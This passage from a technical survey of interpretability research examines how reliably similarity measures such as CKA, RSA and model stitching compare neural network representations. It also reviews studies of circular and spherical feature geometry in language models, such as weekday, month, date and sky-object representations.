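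*ReSi* extends the idea to 24 similarity measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests compare representations with outputs. Networks that differ only in their random seed should have less similar representations if they differ more in accuracy, or in the probabilities they give to each answer. Three tests use groups of networks that were trained differently, and two networks from the same group should have more similar representations than two from different groups. The groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliably an artificial clue (a shortcut) reveals the label, or how heavily the training data is distorted. In the last test, layers that are further apart in a network should have less similar representations.

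The table gives results for BERT on movie reviews and then for a ResNet on images. The "neighbours" column is Jaccard similarity, which measures how much each input's nearest neighbours in the two spaces overlap.

| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.23 / 0.06 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in output probabilities | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
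| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Distorted training data | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other three measure how well the scores separate same-group pairs from mixed pairs, where 1 is perfect separation. Random scores would get about the share of pairs that are same-group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five networks and 0.17 for five such groups.

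No measure does well in every case. Over all the tests, CKA ranks first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The shortcut test is the most relevant to interpretability, because it checks whether two networks rely on the same information. All four measures pass it perfectly for the ResNet, but CKA does poorly for BERT. The correlations with accuracy are weak in all cases, though networks that differ only in their seed may have accuracies too close to rank reliably.

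The known answer is also partly an assumption. The benchmark's designers checked that each group behaved as intended, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a network learns. Two networks with the same behaviour may differ internally, and a measure that correctly detects the difference then gets a lower score.

A similarity score can also depend on the dataset. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) examined whether similarities between models on one dataset carry over to another. They found that this depends mainly on the models' training objective, and less on architecture or size.

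### Similarity inherited from the inputs

Two networks can have similar representations simply because both preserve the similarities among their inputs. Two nearly identical photographs will probably produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, even one with random weights.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with the first layer of a ResNet and 20 images. They made two useless networks by adding large random noise to every weight of a trained one. CKA was 0.99 between the two useless networks, but only 0.95 between the trained network and a version trained further on similar images. The small-sample inflation described in the previous section probably also contributed, because there were so few images and the layer was so wide.

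Their correction uses linear regression to remove the part of each network's similarity table that similarities between the raw inputs can account for, then computes CKA on what remains. The score fell to 0.43 for the two noisy networks and to 0.72 for the two working networks, which puts the pairs in the expected order.

A larger test compared a ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs with each of 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. A measure succeeded on a pair if it scored that pair clearly above pairs of random networks. At the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA succeeded on 0% or 28% of the pairs, depending on how the researchers made the random networks, and corrected CKA succeeded on all of them. From the fifth block onwards, both versions failed almost completely. The correction therefore helps most in early layers, where the networks retain much of their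 inputs' structure.

### Changing the geometry without changing the output

A more direct test is to change a network's representations on purpose while keeping its behaviour the same. In *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) found that CKA can change greatly with no substantial change in behaviour. In a longer paper, *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), they edited several layers until the CKA scores between them matched values they had chosen in advance. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* reports that this barely affected the network's behaviour.

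Adding one neuron can change CKA without changing the output. Suppose we add a third neuron to the square example from the previous section, with values *s*, −*s*, *s* and −*s* for A, B, C and D. The next layer gives it a weight of zero, so the output can't change. CKA between the old layer and the new one is 1/√(1 + 2*s*⁴), which is 0.58 when *s* is 1 and 0.17 when *s* is 2. We can get any score between 0 and 1 by choosing *s*.

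*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out how much a network's hidden representation can vary without changing the output in the simplest case, a two-layer linear network. The hidden activation is *h* = *W₁x* and the output is *W₂h*. *W₂* can undo any invertible linear map of *h*, such as the stretch that turns the square into the diamond, so two networks with exactly the same outputs can have a CKA of 0.86 and a Spearman RSA of 0.

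The network can also carry activity from parts of the input irrelevant to the task, as long as *W₂* cancels it or gives it zero weight. Braun and colleagues derived the full set of weights that solve a given task with the least possible error. To show how large this set is, they took a network that assigns items to places in a hierarchy and chose weights that solved the task perfectly while arranging the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant.

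Ordinary networks don't usually contain elephants, so Braun and colleagues looked for a pressure that would rule them out. Accuracy on new inputs is no help, because it depends only on the product *W₂W₁*, and many hidden geometries share the same product. The same is true of robustness to noise in the inputs. Noise in the weights is different. Large hidden activations amplify any noise in *W₂*, and a large *W₂* amplifies any noise in *W₁*. If *H* is the table of hidden activations for *P* inputs, and the noise in each layer is suitably scaled, then

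expected error = (‖*H*‖² + ‖*W₂*‖²)/(2*P*) + constant

The data determine a single geometry that minimises this sum, apart from rotations and reflections. In the hierarchy task, items closer together in the hierarchy have more similar activations in this geometry. Minimising the size of the weights instead also gives a single geometry, but usually a different one. Two networks can therefore compute the same function, each with a geometry fixed by the task, and still have an RSA score below 1.

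Nonlinear networks can also have different representations but behave the same way. Braun and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then rearranged its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. In a separate experiment, they added disconnected neurons, duplicated neurons or rescaled them, and adjusted the weights to keep the outputs exactly the same. These networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the weights became noisy, as the linear theory suggests.

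Networks can therefore behave similarly without having similar geometry, but this result doesn't show that training usually produces such networks. The digit network's geometry reflected the task until the researchers rearranged it. Training from small initial weights tends to produce solutions with small weights, which are closer to the cases where geometry is informative. A researcher who relies on RSA or CKA has to argue that the networks being studied have solutions of this kind.

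### Important features with little variance

Networks can also have similar geometry but compute different things even if nobody has tampered with them. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to detect two independent features of its input, an easy one that a linear function could compute and a hard one that required a highly nonlinear function. The network learned both perfectly and got both right on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The first few principal components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost no trace of the hard one.

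A simplified calculation shows how unequal variance affects a similarity score. Suppose a network's layer has only two directions, one for an easy feature and one for a hard feature, and the easy direction has ten times the variance. The layer's CKA with a network that represents only the easy feature is 10/√(10² + 1²), or 0.995. Its CKA with a network that represents only the hard feature is 1/√(10² + 1²), or 0.10, even though the original network shares one of its two abilities with each of the others.

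Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern with RSA in trained networks. A network that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In some cases, networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to each other than to networks that computed easy features from the same inputs.

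Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The rest arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, "exactly one of these two inputs is on" needs more than one intermediate boundary, and these can be drawn in different places. The resulting arrangements discard different information, so no map can convert one into another exactly. This spreads the hard feature's variance over more directions and makes networks that compute it look less alike.

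The same problem affects analyses of individual components. Even among the neurons that carried information about the hard feature, most responded more strongly to the easy one. In the original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAEs have the same bias. Training an SAE to minimise squared reconstruction error rewards it for capturing high-variance features, so it may miss a low-variance feature that the network depends on.

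### Joining two networks

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, rather than relying on variance. The researcher runs an input through the first few layers of one network, the front model, and passes the result to the remaining layers of another, the end model. A stitching layer between them, usually a linear map and a shift, is trained while both networks stay frozen. If the combined network works about as well as the end model on its own, the two networks count as similar at that layer.

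Stitching can show more similarity than CKA, or less. A stitching layer can turn the diamond back into the square by halving one neuron's values, and it can discard the unused third neuron that reduced CKA to 0.17, so both pairs would count as identical. But if the front model lacks a feature that the end model needs, stitching should fail, even if that feature accounts for only 5% of the variance and hardly affects CKA.

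Early stitching studies found that networks with different starting weights or training objectives had compatible representations. However, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) build on work by Smith and colleagues to argue, in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, that the method finds similarity too easily. They trained one ResNet on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on copies with a coloured pixel that indicated the class. Without the pixel, the second network performed only slightly better than chance, while the first performed about equally well with or without it. The two networks relied on different information, but their deep layers still scored as highly similar under stitching, whether the stitching layer was trained to match the correct labels, the end model's outputs or its activations. By those layers, both networks have presumably grouped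 the images by class, and a linear map can match one set of groups to the other.

The stitching layer can even extract information that neither network uses. Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a front model trained on ImageNet to an end model trained on CIFAR-10, then trained the stitching layer on images with the coloured pixels. Neither network had been trained on such pixels, but the combined network learned to rely on them. The stitching layer therefore created some of the apparent similarity.

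Their solution is to train the stitching layer on synthetic images. They make each one by adjusting random noise until the front model's activation is almost the same as for a real image. The training target is the end model's own response to the synthetic image. If the front model depends on a pixel and the end model depends on the shape of a cat, that response will be of little use for real cats. With this method, the similarity between the two networks fell to chance, but it fell much less for networks that differed only in their starting weights.

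The method also found differences between ordinary image classifiers and those trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. Standard stitching had rated the two kinds of classifier as similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of functional similarity to show which method is right, but the coloured-pixel networks behave so differently that a high similarity score for them is hard to defend. The study tested only image classifiers.

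### How the neurons are arranged

Similarity measures compare arrangements of inputs, with one point for each input. We can also plot the same activations with one point for each neuron, so that neurons with similar responses are close together. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) call agreement between two arrangements of inputs "decoding alignment" and agreement between two arrangements of neurons "encoding alignment". They argue that decoding alignment doesn't imply encoding alignment.

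Researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. For half of the networks, they added a penalty that pulled together the responses of neurons that preferred the same digit, so that the neurons became specialists. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The table gives averages over 20 random seeds, and each score compares networks with those trained without the penalty.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist neurons |
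|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron arrangement | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred images | 0.318 | 0.282 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. The fall in the fourth row mostly confirms that the penalty worked, since its purpose was to rearrange the neurons. The last row is more important because it shows a difference in behaviour on unfamiliar images that RSA and CKA did not detect. But the difference is small, and the experiment doesn't show that the arrangement of neurons would predict such differences in other networks.

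Another weakness of encoding alignment measures, which RSA and CKA don't share, is that rotating a layer's activations can change the result, because it changes the arrangement of the neurons. These measures therefore make more sense for neurons that each apply a nonlinear function than for the coordinates of the residual stream.

### The argument that hard tasks force agreement

The contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024, is a reason to expect a closer connection between geometry and behaviour than the examples so far might suggest. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it, so networks that solve hard tasks should resemble each other.

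Yamins and Nayebi formalise this. In their theorem from the previous section, where a linear match at two adjacent layers forces individual neurons to match, the number of matching neurons depends on the difficulty of the task. They define difficulty as *m*, the smallest number of nonlinear neurons the layer needs to solve the task. In a layer of *d* neurons, at least a fraction *m*/*d* have an exact counterpart in the other network, apart from scale. For example, if a task needs 600 nonlinear neurons in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% of the layer's neurons have a counterpart.

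A second theorem requires two networks to match only at a late layer, up to a linear map. Their earlier layers must then match as well, one after another back towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The theorem also requires that no layer contain redundant neurons, and it can fail for a set of weights that has zero probability if weights are drawn at random. Training doesn't draw weights at random, so they list the absence of such weights as an assumption to check.

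The theorem also has a version for networks that match only approximately, but its guarantee weakens quickly with depth. Each step back through the layers can multiply the mismatch by a factor *L*, and the bound depends on the square of the mismatch. If *L* is 2 at every step, the squared mismatch could be about a million times larger after ten layers. For deep networks, the theorem may therefore guarantee very little unless the late layers match almost perfectly.

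These theorems don't contradict Braun and colleagues. The contravariance argument depends on nonlinear neurons, so it doesn't apply to linear networks. Their digit networks with extra neurons break the rule against redundancy, and the elephant example had to preserve only the predicted digits on the training images. The disagreement is about whether real networks are more like these examples or the networks the theorems cover.

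Yamins and Nayebi point out that raw RSA and CKA scores can be low even when the theorems apply. Four copies of the square's first neuron produce the same distances as one neuron with doubled values, which is enough to turn the square into the diamond. They show that one can remove such redundant parts, leaving a core geometry that must match. For transformers, they find that the residual stream aligns only up to a linear map, and individual parts match only inside the attention heads and blocks of neurons.

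According to Yamins and Nayebi's theory, linear regression from one network's activations to another's should predict behaviour better than RSA or CKA when the networks perform well. A 2024 study by Bo and colleagues found the opposite. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the study included many networks with random weights and poor performance, which their theory doesn't cover. This is reasonable, but they haven't yet tested the prediction on networks the theory does cover.

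### Predicting behaviour on new data

A similarity score would be most useful if it predicted something researchers hadn't yet measured. Cui and colleagues report that corrected scores on familiar data correlate with accuracy on unfamiliar data better than the original scores do. Sweeney tried to predict how much a network's training on one task would help it with another.

His theorem is based on the pairs of tasks from the previous section, which have identical activations but perpendicular updates to the output layer. Any measure that uses only activations must give the two tasks in a pair the same score as it gives a task compared with itself.

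The proof uses the update to the output layer's weights. For one example, this is proportional to the outer product of the activation *a* and the error *e*, the vector of differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. The dot product of the updates for two examples is therefore proportional to (*a* · *a*′)(*e* · *e*′). If two tasks use entirely different labels, and the network considers only the labels for the current task, their error vectors have no nonzero entries in common, so the dot product of the updates is zero however similar the activations are. The theorem covers only the output layer, and Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is uninformative in general.

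He therefore designed a score that compares activations and errors together. In one test, the prompts were fixed and only the words used as labels changed, so the activations were identical. Activation similarity picked the best first training task 20% of the time, which is chance, and the new score picked it 66.7% of the time. This test favours the new score by design. Across 100 more natural subject areas with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the two approaches performed about equally well.

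Sweeney also tested nine collections of molecules written as text, and measured how much training on one collection improved a model's predictions on another. The new score had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the improvement (*p* = 0.006). The correlation for activation similarity was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.081), though that alone doesn't show that it was a worse predictor. In this test, a single number for a whole space predicted behaviour on new data, but it was calculated from the network's errors as well as the geometry of its activations.

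## Circles, curves and spheres observed in language models

To find out whether a language model places the weekdays on a circle, researchers have to look for the circle itself, because a similarity score between two spaces doesn't describe the shape of either. A PCA plot of all the model's activations is unlikely to show the circle, because the weekday matters in only a small share of texts.

### When a feature needs more than one dimension

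Engels and colleagues state their definition of an irreducible feature in symbols. Let *f* be the list of numbers that a feature assigns to an input. We rotate the list with a matrix *R*, shift it by a constant *c*, and split the result into two shorter lists, *a* and *b*:

*Rf* + *c* = (*a*, *b*)

The feature is reducible if some choice of *R* and *c* makes it either separable, meaning that *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*)*p*(*b*), or a mixture. A bell-shaped cloud of points is always separable, because we can rotate it until its long and short axes line up with the coordinates. The feature is a mixture if *b* is zero for some share *w* of the inputs, and the remaining inputs form a separate group:

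*p*(*a*, *b*) = *w* *p*(*a*)*δ*(*b*) + (1 − *w*) *p*′(*a*, *b*)

Here *δ*(*b*) means that *b* is exactly zero, and *p*′ is the distribution of the remaining inputs. An example is a representation that gives each breed of dog its own axis, because a text about a beagle uses only the beagle axis.

Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is

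*S*(*f*) = min *I*(*a*; *b*), taken over all rotations

where *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that *a* reveals about *b*. For features with two dimensions, they tried 1,000 angles and estimated the information at each one by sorting the points into a 40 × 40 grid. An index near zero means that some rotation makes the two parts nearly independent.

The mixture index is

*M_ε*(*f*) = max over *v* and *c* of *P*(|*v* · *f* + *c*| < *ε*√E[(*v* · *f* + *c*)²])

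In two dimensions, *v* and *c* define a line, and the index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around any line. With *ε* = 0.1, the band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' typical distance from the line. The table gives both indices for three simple shapes.

| Shape | Separability index | Mixture index (*ε* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Round, bell-shaped cloud | 0 | 0.08 |
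| Cross, with half of the inputs on each of two perpendicular lines | 1 bit | At least 0.5 |
| Seven evenly spaced points on a circle | 1.95 bits | 0.29 |

An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The cloud has a low separability index, and the cross has a high mixture index. The seven points score better on these measures, but a line through Monday and Tuesday contains two sevenths of them, which raises their mixture index. A strict reading of the definition would even count seven exact points as a mixture. Spreading the points around the whole circle would lower the mixture index to 0.22. The case for treating the weekday as a single two-dimensional feature is therefore stronger if the positions between the days also have meaning in the model.

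### Searching an autoencoder's dictionary

Engels and colleagues wanted to find such features without choosing the concepts in advance, so they started with the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE could rebuild every point on a circle from two dictionary entries, but it would need both for almost every input. It can lower its sparsity penalty by learning many entries that point to different places around the circle and using only a few for each input. Neighbouring entries then point in similar directions, so a circle should leave a cluster of similar entries in the dictionary.

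They checked this reasoning on artificial data. An SAE with two entries used both for every point on a circle, while an SAE with ten entries spread them around the circle and used only some of them for each point. In a second test, they placed two circles in separate planes of a ten-dimensional space and trained an SAE with 64 entries on the points. Clustering the entries recovered both circles almost exactly.

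For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, they took an existing SAE with about 25,000 entries for layer 7. They grouped the entries into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them, which is equivalent to grouping by cosine similarity. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations from that cluster's entries alone, ignoring inputs that activated none of them. This removed most of the unrelated information. They then applied PCA to the rebuilt activations.

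Of the roughly 500 clusters inspected by eye, one contained the days of the week, another the months of the year and a third the years of the 20th century, each in order around a circle. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the cluster's entries were active, which corresponds to distance from the circle's centre, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

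Engels and colleagues tested whether the indices would have picked out these clusters. They scored the planes formed by components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, averaged each index over the planes, and ranked the clusters by *S* × (1 − *M*). The days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th out of 1,000. Combining the indices another way ranked them 8th, 105th and 12th, so the months' position depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of formula. Several clusters with no obvious meaning also ranked above the days, including one for the word "such", so the score can narrow a search but a person still has to recognise the shape.

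The calendar order is strong evidence that the circles are not accidents. Seven days can be arranged on a ring in 360 different orders, ignoring rotations and mirror images, and only one is the order of the week. Twelve months can be arranged in about 20 million orders.

The search of Mistral 7B used a larger dictionary, with 65,536 entries for each of three layers. Clustering all the entries was too slow, so Engels and colleagues linked each entry to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5. In layer 8 this left about 2,700 groups. They inspected about 2,000 and found the days and months again, with "winter" between December and January, but no other clear examples.

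They could not explain why they found so few. Perhaps they failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most multidimensional features have more than two dimensions, the clustering missed some, or there are not many to find. Their work on superposition offers a possible reason for the last of these. They prove that a *d*-dimensional space has room for at least

(1/*k*) e^(*C*(*d*/*k*²)*δ*²)

nearly perpendicular subspaces of *k* dimensions, where *δ* is the overlap allowed and *C* is a constant. Going from lines to planes cuts the exponent to a quarter. If the true capacity is close to this bound, a model has good reason to keep its features small. However, their upper bound is far higher, so the cost of planes could be much lower.

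### The argument over "linear"

The first version of the paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. It led to a debate among interpretability researchers about whether a circle in a plane is a counterexample to linearity. A single matrix can map an activation to both of the circle's coordinates, and the plane containing the circle is a linear subspace.

Engels and colleagues largely accepted the point and changed the title. They now divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims, that every feature lies along a single line and that an activation is a sum of a few features. Their circles contradict only the first. They call the circles linear because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension.

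In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah argues that his team had conflated the two claims in earlier work, and that the claim about dimensions is less important. He reserves "linear" for representations that follow two rules. The first is that features combine by addition, so the activation for a French sentence about Monday contains a French part plus a Monday part. The second is that scaling a feature changes only its intensity, so doubling the Monday part should make the activation represent Monday more strongly, not turn it into Tuesday.

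The second rule restricts the possible shapes by requiring each day to lie on its own ray from a zero point, so that a change of meaning is a change of angle. A line of years that passes through zero would break the rule, because doubling the vector for one year would give the vector for another. The cone in GPT-2 fits the rule well, because distance from the centre corresponds to intensity and angle to the day.

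The circles are linear by Olah's definition, and most existing tools still work on them. For example, a probe trained to detect Monday finds the Monday ray. If addition or scaling failed, researchers would have to rethink much more, including how to interpret a model's weights. The dispute is therefore mainly about words, but the circles are still hard to describe as lists of components. No ray on a continuous circle is more fundamental than the others, so an SAE that divides the circle into ten entries gives one of many equally good lists.

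Olah also asks how to tell a multidimensional feature from a set of one-dimensional features that occur together. He suggests continuity as evidence. If a model places midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, describing the days as one feature is more natural. Even then, both descriptions may be possible, as a later paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread found for a model's count of the characters in a line.

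His last warning is that when the first two components of a PCA show a clean circle, the other components may not be noise. Neighbouring points on a smooth curve have nearly parallel vectors, which makes them hard to tell apart. A model may therefore bend the curve through extra dimensions to separate them, and the other components may be what keeps neighbouring values distinct.

### Testing a chosen shape

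PCA also provides no score for whether the points fit a circle better than a line. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) address this by comparing shapes specified in advance. Ordinary multidimensional scaling places points so that the distances between them match a given table. In the supervised version, the researcher uses labels, such as dates, to calculate the distances that a hypothesised shape would produce, then looks for a projection of the activations that reproduces those distances.

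For dates, the label *y* runs from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. The table shows the distances that four hypotheses predict for two dates whose labels differ by *δ*.

| Hypothesis | Distance | A quarter of a year apart | Half a year apart | First and last day of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | *δ* | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(π*δ*/2) | 0.77 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Circle | 2 sin(π min(*δ*, 1 − *δ*)) | 1.41 | 2.00 | 0 |
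| Clusters | 1 if the labels differ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For each hypothesis, the method finds the matrix *W* that minimises

Σ (‖*W*(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*)‖² − *d*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*)²)²

where *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are activations and *d* is the predicted distance. *W* reduces each activation to three dimensions. The researchers then apply it to activations that they left out of the fitting and calculate the stress:

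stress = Σ (‖*Wxᵢ* − *Wxⱼ*‖ − *dᵢⱼ*)² / Σ *dᵢⱼ*²

A stress of zero means the projected activations have exactly the predicted distances. *W* can drop any direction that doesn't help match them, so the shape may account for little of the variance.

Tiblias and colleagues applied this to short texts about three people and when each did something. One kind of text gave the dates on which they took a bus and ended with "The first person that took a bus was". The main tests used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with two to three billion parameters, and the researchers repeated them on Llama models with up to 70 billion. Dates fitted a circle best, while durations fitted a line with logarithmic spacing, on which the step from days to weeks is about as long as the step from months to years. The researchers acknowledge that the logarithmic spacing of their own examples may have produced the result for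 durations.

The best shape also depended on the question. When the same kind of text ended by asking who was born in spring, the activations at the final token formed separate clusters instead of a circle. A model therefore doesn't necessarily have one fixed shape for dates, and a shape found with one prompt may be absent with another.

Supervised methods can find patterns in noise because *W* has thousands of adjustable entries. Tiblias and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the labels. For Llama-3.2-3B on the duration texts, shuffling lowered the fit, measured as the negative logarithm of the stress, from 2.17 to 0.47. So the order in the activations is real, but its shape is less certain. Several hypotheses often scored nearly the same, and the researchers resampled their data 500 times to separate them. Resampling can show that a ranking is stable for one dataset, but it adds no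 new evidence, and a stable difference may still be too small to matter.

In a test on the world's cities, a sphere scored higher than the alternatives in all three small models, with 2.29 against 2.12 for the runner-up in Llama-3.2-3B. The method compares only the shapes researchers propose, so the highest-scoring shape may still be a poor description.

### Finding a curve among other information

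Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, avoids having to propose a shape. His method, the Manifold Probe, still needs a label for each input, but it learns the shape from the data. It assumes that each activation is a sum,

*x* = *φ*(*z*) + *η*

where *z* is the value of the concept, such as a year, *φ*(*z*) is the corresponding point on the manifold, and *η* contains everything else in the activation. The aim is to recover *φ*.

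An ordinary probe tries to predict *z*, which works badly for many shapes. If we number the weekdays from 0 to 6 and place them evenly around a circle, the best linear prediction of the number from a day's position explains only 66% of its variance, because no linear function can match the jump from 6 back to 0. But a linear function can perfectly predict the cosine and sine of the day's angle.

Modell therefore lets the probe choose which functions of *z* to predict. In the first stage it searches for a smooth function *f* and a linear readout of the activation, with weights *w* and constant *b*, that minimise

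Σ (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *w* · *xᵢ* − *b*)² + penalties for large weights and for bends in *f*

The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise setting *f* to zero everywhere would be a trivial solution. The probe then searches for a second function uncorrelated with the first, then a third, and so on. For the weekday circle, the first two functions would be the cosine and sine, or a rotated version of them.

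The second stage finds where the model stores each function. It uses linear regression to predict the activations from *f₁*, *f₂* and so on, which gives each function a direction *u₁*, *u₂* and so on. The estimated manifold is

*φ*(*z*) = *u₁f₁*(*z*) + *u₂f₂*(*z*) + …

Modell tried the probe on Llama 2-7b, using 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. He fitted it to half of them and tested it on the rest. In the middle of the network, the most predictable function of the year was almost the same as the year itself, which an ordinary probe would also have found. The probe also found other predictable functions, so the years lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions. After a rotation that made the functions easier to interpret, the first five roughly picked out different decades, though the probe explained only 34% to 44% of the variance in each on the test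 half.

The same procedure on 17,381 places in the United States found functions that were more predictable than latitude or longitude. After rotation, many were each concentrated on a single state. An ordinary probe would show a flat map because it fits only two coordinates. The Manifold Probe's results suggest a sheet bent so that a linear readout can separate states.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that *η* is independent of *z*. Film titles from the 1950s may differ from recent ones in language and genre as well as date. If so, the average activation for each year includes those differences, and so does the estimated curve. The method also needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of labelled examples for the largest models. Modell then went beyond observing the curve by steering the model along it, which tests whether the model uses the curve.

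### The night sky

A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a manifold with an intrinsic dimension of two. They chose 188 objects in the night sky: the 85 brightest stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 others, such as the Andromeda Galaxy. They put each object's name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activation at the last token in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters.

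The researchers applied PCA at each layer and used linear regression to predict an object's position from the first four or eight components. The position was given by three coordinates on a sphere of radius 1. To test the prediction for Sirius, for example, they fitted the regression to the other 187 objects.

The regression worked well in six of the seven models, where the best fits explained 65–85% of the variance in position, with median errors of 12 to 21 degrees. A random guess would typically be 90 degrees off, and a constellation extends about 10 to 15 degrees from its centre. In one of the six, Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters, 88 layers), the sphere was especially prominent at layer 66, where it filled most of the first four principal components. The remaining direction separated stars from constellations.

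A good regression score doesn't establish that the shape is a sphere, because a flat star chart contains much of the same information. A chart's two coordinates are declination, the celestial equivalent of latitude, and right ascension, the equivalent of longitude. Declination is almost identical to one of the sphere's three coordinates. Right ascension better distinguishes a chart from a sphere because it jumps from 360 degrees to 0, so a chart places some neighbouring stars at opposite edges.

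Berdnikov and Liokumovich therefore modelled the squared distance between each pair of activations as a weighted sum of the squared differences in each coordinate of the sphere and the chart. Right ascension had a weight of zero or less, while the sphere's other two coordinates remained important. This is good evidence against a flat chart in the leading components. They also found no consistent relationship between a star's distance from Earth and its distance from the centre of the model's sphere, so the model doesn't seem to use a three-dimensional map of space.

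The sphere depends strongly on the wording of the prompts. With more general sentences, such as "the temperature of X is", the fit was almost zero in the first eight components and weak in the first 32. The researchers also started with more varied prompts and kept the kinds that gave better results, which probably inflated the reported fit somewhat. Since the chosen prompts ask for nearby objects, the activation at the last token may partly represent the model's candidate answers. Two stars in the same part of the sky would then have similar activations because their prompts have similar answers.

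Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) reanalysed the activations in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* and dispute that the shape is a simple sphere. In five of the seven models, they found spherical harmonics, a series of patterns on a sphere analogous to the note and overtones of a vibrating string. The first group is the three ordinary coordinates of a point on a sphere. The next group has five patterns that change faster across the sky, and the one after that has seven.

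The two results can be reconciled. The first three patterns alone form the sphere that Berdnikov and Liokumovich saw, and the later ones bend it through more dimensions. Two numbers are still enough to locate an object on the resulting surface. This illustrates Olah's warning that a clean picture in the leading components may leave out part of the shape.

### Shapes without an evident use

None of these methods can establish that a model uses the shape it contains. GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months, but when Engels and colleagues tested it on calendar problems, it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12. Mistral 7B also has both circles, but it answered 31 and 125 correctly, so a plot of the circles would not have revealed which model could do the arithmetic.

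The small models that Tiblias and colleagues studied show the same gap. In the Llama models, a better fit to the best shape was associated with higher accuracy (rank correlation 0.51). The Qwen and Gemma models also had shapes that fitted well, but their answers were no better than chance, and the correlation disappeared. Their orderly representations of dates evidently did not lead to correct answers.

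The sky sphere raises the opposite problem, because a model can give accurate coordinates without showing the shape. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found little sign of a sphere in only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. When they asked it directly for coordinates and let it reason first, it placed over 70% of the objects within one degree. Other models that could reason first were similarly accurate. This is far better than the 12 to 21 degrees that the sphere would allow, so the sphere alone cannot be enough for these models to recall coordinates.

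A circle can appear even when no network has been trained to use it. Storan and colleagues counted how often the names of the months occurred near each other in 17 million words of Wikipedia, and calculated a vector for each month from those counts alone. The vectors formed a circle in calendar order.

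## Theory and toy models of where the shapes come from

The months form a circle in the vectors that Storan and colleagues obtained from word counts because writers mention nearby months together more often than distant ones. Vectors whose similarities follow that pattern tend to form a circle.

### From similarities to a circle

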